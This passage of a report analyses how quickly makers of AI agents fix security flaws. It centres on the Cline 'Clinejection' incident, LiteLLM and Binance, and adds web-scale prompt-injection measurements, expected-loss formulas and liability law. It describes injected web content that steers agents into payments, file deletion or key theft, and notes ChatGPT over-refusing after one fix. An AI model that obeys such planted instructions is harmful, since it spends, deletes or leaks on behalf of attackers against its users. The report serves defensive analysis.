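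Khan had tested the flaw on a public copy of the project to avoid attacking Cline itself, and the attacker probably took the method from that copy, as Bargury concludes. Another security company had already described this kind of misconfiguration, so other people could have found the flaw independently. Keeping the report private therefore protected Cline less than it might have expected.

Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Publication often speeds up a fix, though rarely this much. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

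Cline also began replacing its publishing credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry programmers use to install JavaScript packages. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they held working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. Khan passed the warning on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every credential and that users did not need to do anything. It had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one.

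At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the right token.

### Actual and possible harm

The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's computer, but was otherwise the same as the previous release. Rizwan reports that the attacker accessed no user data and that Cline's editor extensions were unaffected.

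A report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* puts the package's downloads at around 90,000 a week. That average rate would mean about 4,300 downloads in eight hours. Fewer people were probably affected, because automated systems also download packages and some users download the same one repeatedly.

The possible harm was far greater. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that Cline had more than five million users and that its editor extension could update itself. A malicious version could have read source code and login keys on a large share of users' computers. If the attacker did steal the extension credentials, they could have published such a version at any time until Cline replaced them on 9 February. Cline's audit found no sign that anyone had published one.

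GitHub's advisory rates the unauthorised release as Low severity, while Bargury considers the breach as severe as possible. The low rating is reasonable for what the package did, but a bad basis for deciding how quickly to fix the workflow. Cline could not have known in January that whoever stole its credentials would use them for something so harmless.

### The late response and the missed credential

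Willison (2026), in *Clinejection*, attributes the exploitation to Cline's failure to handle the report promptly. That delay explains how the attacker could steal the credentials, but not why one of them still worked eight days after Cline removed the workflow.

If Cline had met a 14-day deadline, it would have removed the workflow by 15 January, and the attacker would have had nothing to exploit on 28 January. A 90-day deadline would have run until 1 April, so Cline could have met it and still lost its credentials.

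The 17 February release also depended on the failed credential replacement. Even after 39 days of delay, Cline could have prevented the release by revoking the right token, and the 10 February warning gave it a second chance to do so. Delay therefore explains only part of the incident. Under a rule that measured only how soon Cline removed the vulnerable workflow, the case would have been closed on 9 February, while an attacker still had a working credential.

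Cline now requires staff to test whether the actual credential still works. It is also setting up a formal process, with defined response times, for handling vulnerability reports. Cline admitted to Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

### LiteLLM and Binance

Two other incidents in 2026 involved AI software and did much more damage, but there is no good evidence that either followed a delay in fixing a known flaw.

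LiteLLM is a program that connects other software to language models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The malicious code collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from the computers it ran on. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders Dholakia and Jaff, reports that the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

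According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the attackers had obtained a publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its software. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the compromise of Trivy to 19 March. LiteLLM could in principle have replaced its token in the five days before the attack on LiteLLM, but these accounts do not establish that it knew the scanner had exposed the token. The attack also didn't involve misleading a language model, so it is weak evidence about agents.

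The theft of more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance involved an internal AI tool. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's report. In September, attackers posing as recruiters tricked an employee into installing malware. On 20 October, they used that employee's computer and the AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. One of those devices had a permission that let them reach the system for authorising transfers. They began the theft nine days later.

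ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* describes the attackers as exploiting a flaw in Binance's AI tool, but does not report that Binance already knew about it. Binance did know about an earlier intrusion in June, when an engineer installed a tampered program, and it replaced the device and the engineer's credentials in response. That intrusion was evidence that attackers were interested in the company, which is different from knowing about a weakness in one of its tools. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance rebuilt its AI tools and access controls after the theft.

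The Binance theft was so large that, if it counted as a cost of delay, it would dominate any estimate of the cost of slow fixes to agents, even though the published facts do not show that a faster fix was possible.

### Prompt injection on the open web

Searches for planted instructions on ordinary websites give some idea of how often agents meet them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for almost 4,000 typical phrases and checked the matches for false alarms. They confirmed about 12,000 injections on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or roughly one host in 87,000. Two other sources brought the total to about 15,300 injections. The search will have missed any injection with unusual wording.

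About 81% of the injections in the crawl came from the website's own operator, and most were not attacks on an agent's user. Many were meant to keep AI systems from copying content or to reveal automated visitors. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. In a test, 13 models summarised pages that contained injections. They followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of cases when given plain text, but in only 0.2% to 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved.

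Google ran a similar search and found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Most were crude, with few attempts to steal data and no significant use of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. Google expected attacks to become more common and sophisticated. Its data did not include email or most social media, which are probably better places to attack a particular person's agent.

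Some of the injections clearly have a criminal purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one, found by the security firm Forcepoint, that gives an agent complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Others try to delete files or obtain secret keys. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although several websites shared templates, which suggests some organisation.

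In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites designed to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

A website with a payment instruction is evidence of an attempt, but none of these findings shows that an agent paid anyone. The findings still make it hard to argue that nobody will try to exploit a flaw in an agent that can make payments.

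### What a fix costs

Fixing a vulnerability has downsides too, and sometimes they are a good reason to wait. The most obvious is lost functionality, though Cline's losses were small compared with the risk. It gave up its automatic responses to issues, so its developers had to sort issues by hand, and it stopped using the cache in its release workflows, which probably made builds a few minutes slower.

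The disruption at LiteLLM was larger. The company said it was pausing all new releases until it had reviewed its supply chain, according to a statement reproduced in *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from METU, a Turkish university. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the next clean version came out on 30 March, six days after the attack. During a pause like this, customers also wait for unrelated bug fixes, including security fixes.

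A restriction can also block legitimate work. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* quotes the finder of the ZombieAgent attack as saying that, after OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak, ChatGPT refused to add anything to a web address even when explicitly told to. The fix did not stop ZombieAgent, and it could inconvenience someone who wanted ChatGPT to open a search page with particular dates filled in.

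A faulty fix can do harm if people rely on it. Cline believed it had revoked the exposed token when it told users they did not need to do anything. A user who had been avoiding updates might reasonably have started installing them again.

Fixing one flaw also takes engineers away from others. This is easy to overlook because it does not show up as an outage. The problem is especially serious for prompt injection, because no fix is final. A company that treats every new wording of an attack as an emergency may never have time to restrict the tools that make injections dangerous.

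### When to install a patch

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) studied the same trade-off for conventional software. Its model compares the risk of an attack, which grows as more people learn how to exploit the flaw, with the risk that the patch itself causes problems, which falls as other users find its faults and the maker corrects them. An administrator should install the patch when the expected cost of waiting exceeds the expected cost of installing it. Using data on past patches, the paper identified 10 days and 30 days after release as good times to install one.

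Those periods are too long for many current flaws, because attacks often start within days of disclosure and a developer that hosts its own agent can undo a bad update much faster than administrators could in 2002. The model is still useful for explaining why the right delay depends on the kind of change.

Waiting a day before installing routine updates would have protected users from both malicious LiteLLM versions and the unauthorised Cline release. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package for running the program that kept its components at set versions, were not affected. But waiting a day to install an urgent security fix gives attackers another day to exploit the vulnerability. An organisation therefore needs to distinguish urgent fixes from routine updates, which is difficult if the maker puts a security fix in an ordinary release without saying so.

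Disabling a tool rarely requires waiting, because it usually needs no new code and the administrator can reverse it within minutes if it interrupts someone's work.

### A simple expected-loss comparison

The choice between leaving a feature on and switching it off can be written as a comparison of daily costs. Let p be the chance that someone exploits the flaw on a given day, L the average loss if they do, and c the daily cost of disabling the feature. Leaving the feature on has an expected cost of p × L per day, so disabling it is cheaper if

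p × L > c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's email assistant has a zero-click flaw with a 0.2% chance of being exploited each day. A successful attack would cost $4 million on average, and doing without the assistant costs $5,000 a day in staff time. The expected loss from leaving the assistant on is 0.002 × $4 million = $8,000 a day, more than the $5,000 cost of switching it off, so the company should switch it off.

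A partial mitigation can change this answer. If it costs m per day and removes a share r of the expected loss, the total daily cost is

m + (1 − r) × p × L

Suppose the company can stop the assistant from sending messages outside the organisation. The restriction costs $1,000 a day and removes 75% of the expected loss. The total is $1,000 + 0.25 × $8,000 = $3,000 a day, which is less than leaving the assistant alone or switching it off. Once the restriction is in place, switching the assistant off would cost another $4,000 a day to avoid the remaining expected loss of $2,000 a day.

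The result depends on how well the mitigation works. A filter that also costs $1,000 a day but removes only 10% of the expected loss, because attackers can easily evade it, would bring the total to $8,200, slightly worse than doing nothing. With these numbers, a mitigation has to remove more than half of the expected loss to be better than switching the assistant off.

The daily chance of exploitation matters even more, as the table shows for the restriction that removes 75% of the loss.

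| Daily chance of exploitation | Leave it on | Restrict it | Switch it off | Cheapest option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02% | $800 | $1,200 | $5,000 | Leave it on |
| 0.2% | $8,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 | Restrict it |
| 2% | $80,000 | $21,000 | $5,000 | Switch it off |

Nobody can estimate this chance for an agent to within a factor of ten, so the formula cannot settle close cases. Cline's attacker first used the flaw 38 days after Cline introduced it, but one incident does not establish a rate. Web scans count planted instructions, not successful attacks. The chance can also rise suddenly when a researcher publishes the flaw or someone notices a public test of it, so a company should repeat the comparison whenever it learns something new.

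The average loss is also hard to estimate, because rare disasters can account for most of it. Suppose 95 of 100 attackers do minor damage that costs $50,000 to clean up, and the other five cause $80 million of damage each. The average loss is about $4 million, roughly 80 times the loss from a typical attack. Someone who estimated the loss from the Cline release alone would probably get a figure near the $50,000 end of the range.

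The cost of disabling a feature is usually easier to estimate, since a company can look at how much its staff use it. Sometimes that estimate is enough to make the decision. If sorting issues by hand would have cost Cline $500 a day, and an attack would have cost $4 million on average, keeping the workflow made sense only if the chance of exploitation was below 0.0125% a day, or about one attack in 22 years. Cline had reason to doubt the chance was that low from the day Khan's report arrived, since any GitHub user could carry out the attack.

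### Who pays for the loss

The comparison also assumes that whoever makes the decision bears the full loss, which is often untrue. In the first example, if switching off the agent costs its maker $5,000 a day in refunds, but customers bear nine-tenths of the damage from an attack, the maker's own expected loss from leaving the flaw open is only $800 a day. The maker would save money by leaving it open, even though the combined cost to the maker and its customers would be higher. Legal liability can bring the maker's loss closer to the total by making it pay for more of the harm.

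The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use only online. The directive therefore covers agents on ordinary websites, which the Cyber Resilience Act probably does not cover.

Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. When judging whether a product was defective, a court considers the safety people are entitled to expect and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect results from a missing security update that was within its control. It also cannot reduce its liability on the grounds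 that a criminal exploited the defect.

It is less clear how courts will treat instruction confusion, since no update removes it. A maker can escape liability for a defect that no one could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but prompt injection is already well known in the industry. The maker could better argue that people are not entitled to expect an agent that never makes this mistake. That argument would be much weaker if the maker had ignored a report for weeks when it could have disabled the affected tool in an afternoon.

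The directive limits who can claim and for what damage, which makes it less important for agents than it first appears. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for professional purposes. An agent that permanently deleted someone's private photographs could lead to a claim, but one that leaked a company's contracts or sent a fake resignation letter could not, unless it also caused damage that the directive recognises. Victims might still have claims under contracts or data protection law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

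The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken action over known flaws in conventional software. The credit bureau Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million after a breach that exposed the data of about 147 million people. The FTC alleged that Equifax's security team had ordered staff to patch a critical flaw within 48 hours but never checked that they did. Cline made a similar mistake when it relied on a management page to confirm that its token was gone. In January 2022, the FTC warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps against Log4j, a flaw in a widely used software component, or similar known vulnerabilities.

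A company can also face legal claims without any breach. In July 2025, the biotechnology company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold US agencies gene-sequencing systems with security vulnerabilities and misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity standards. The government argued that the claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities. A company that sells agents to the government could face the same argument if it promised to meet a security standard while knowingly leaving a serious flaw unfixed.
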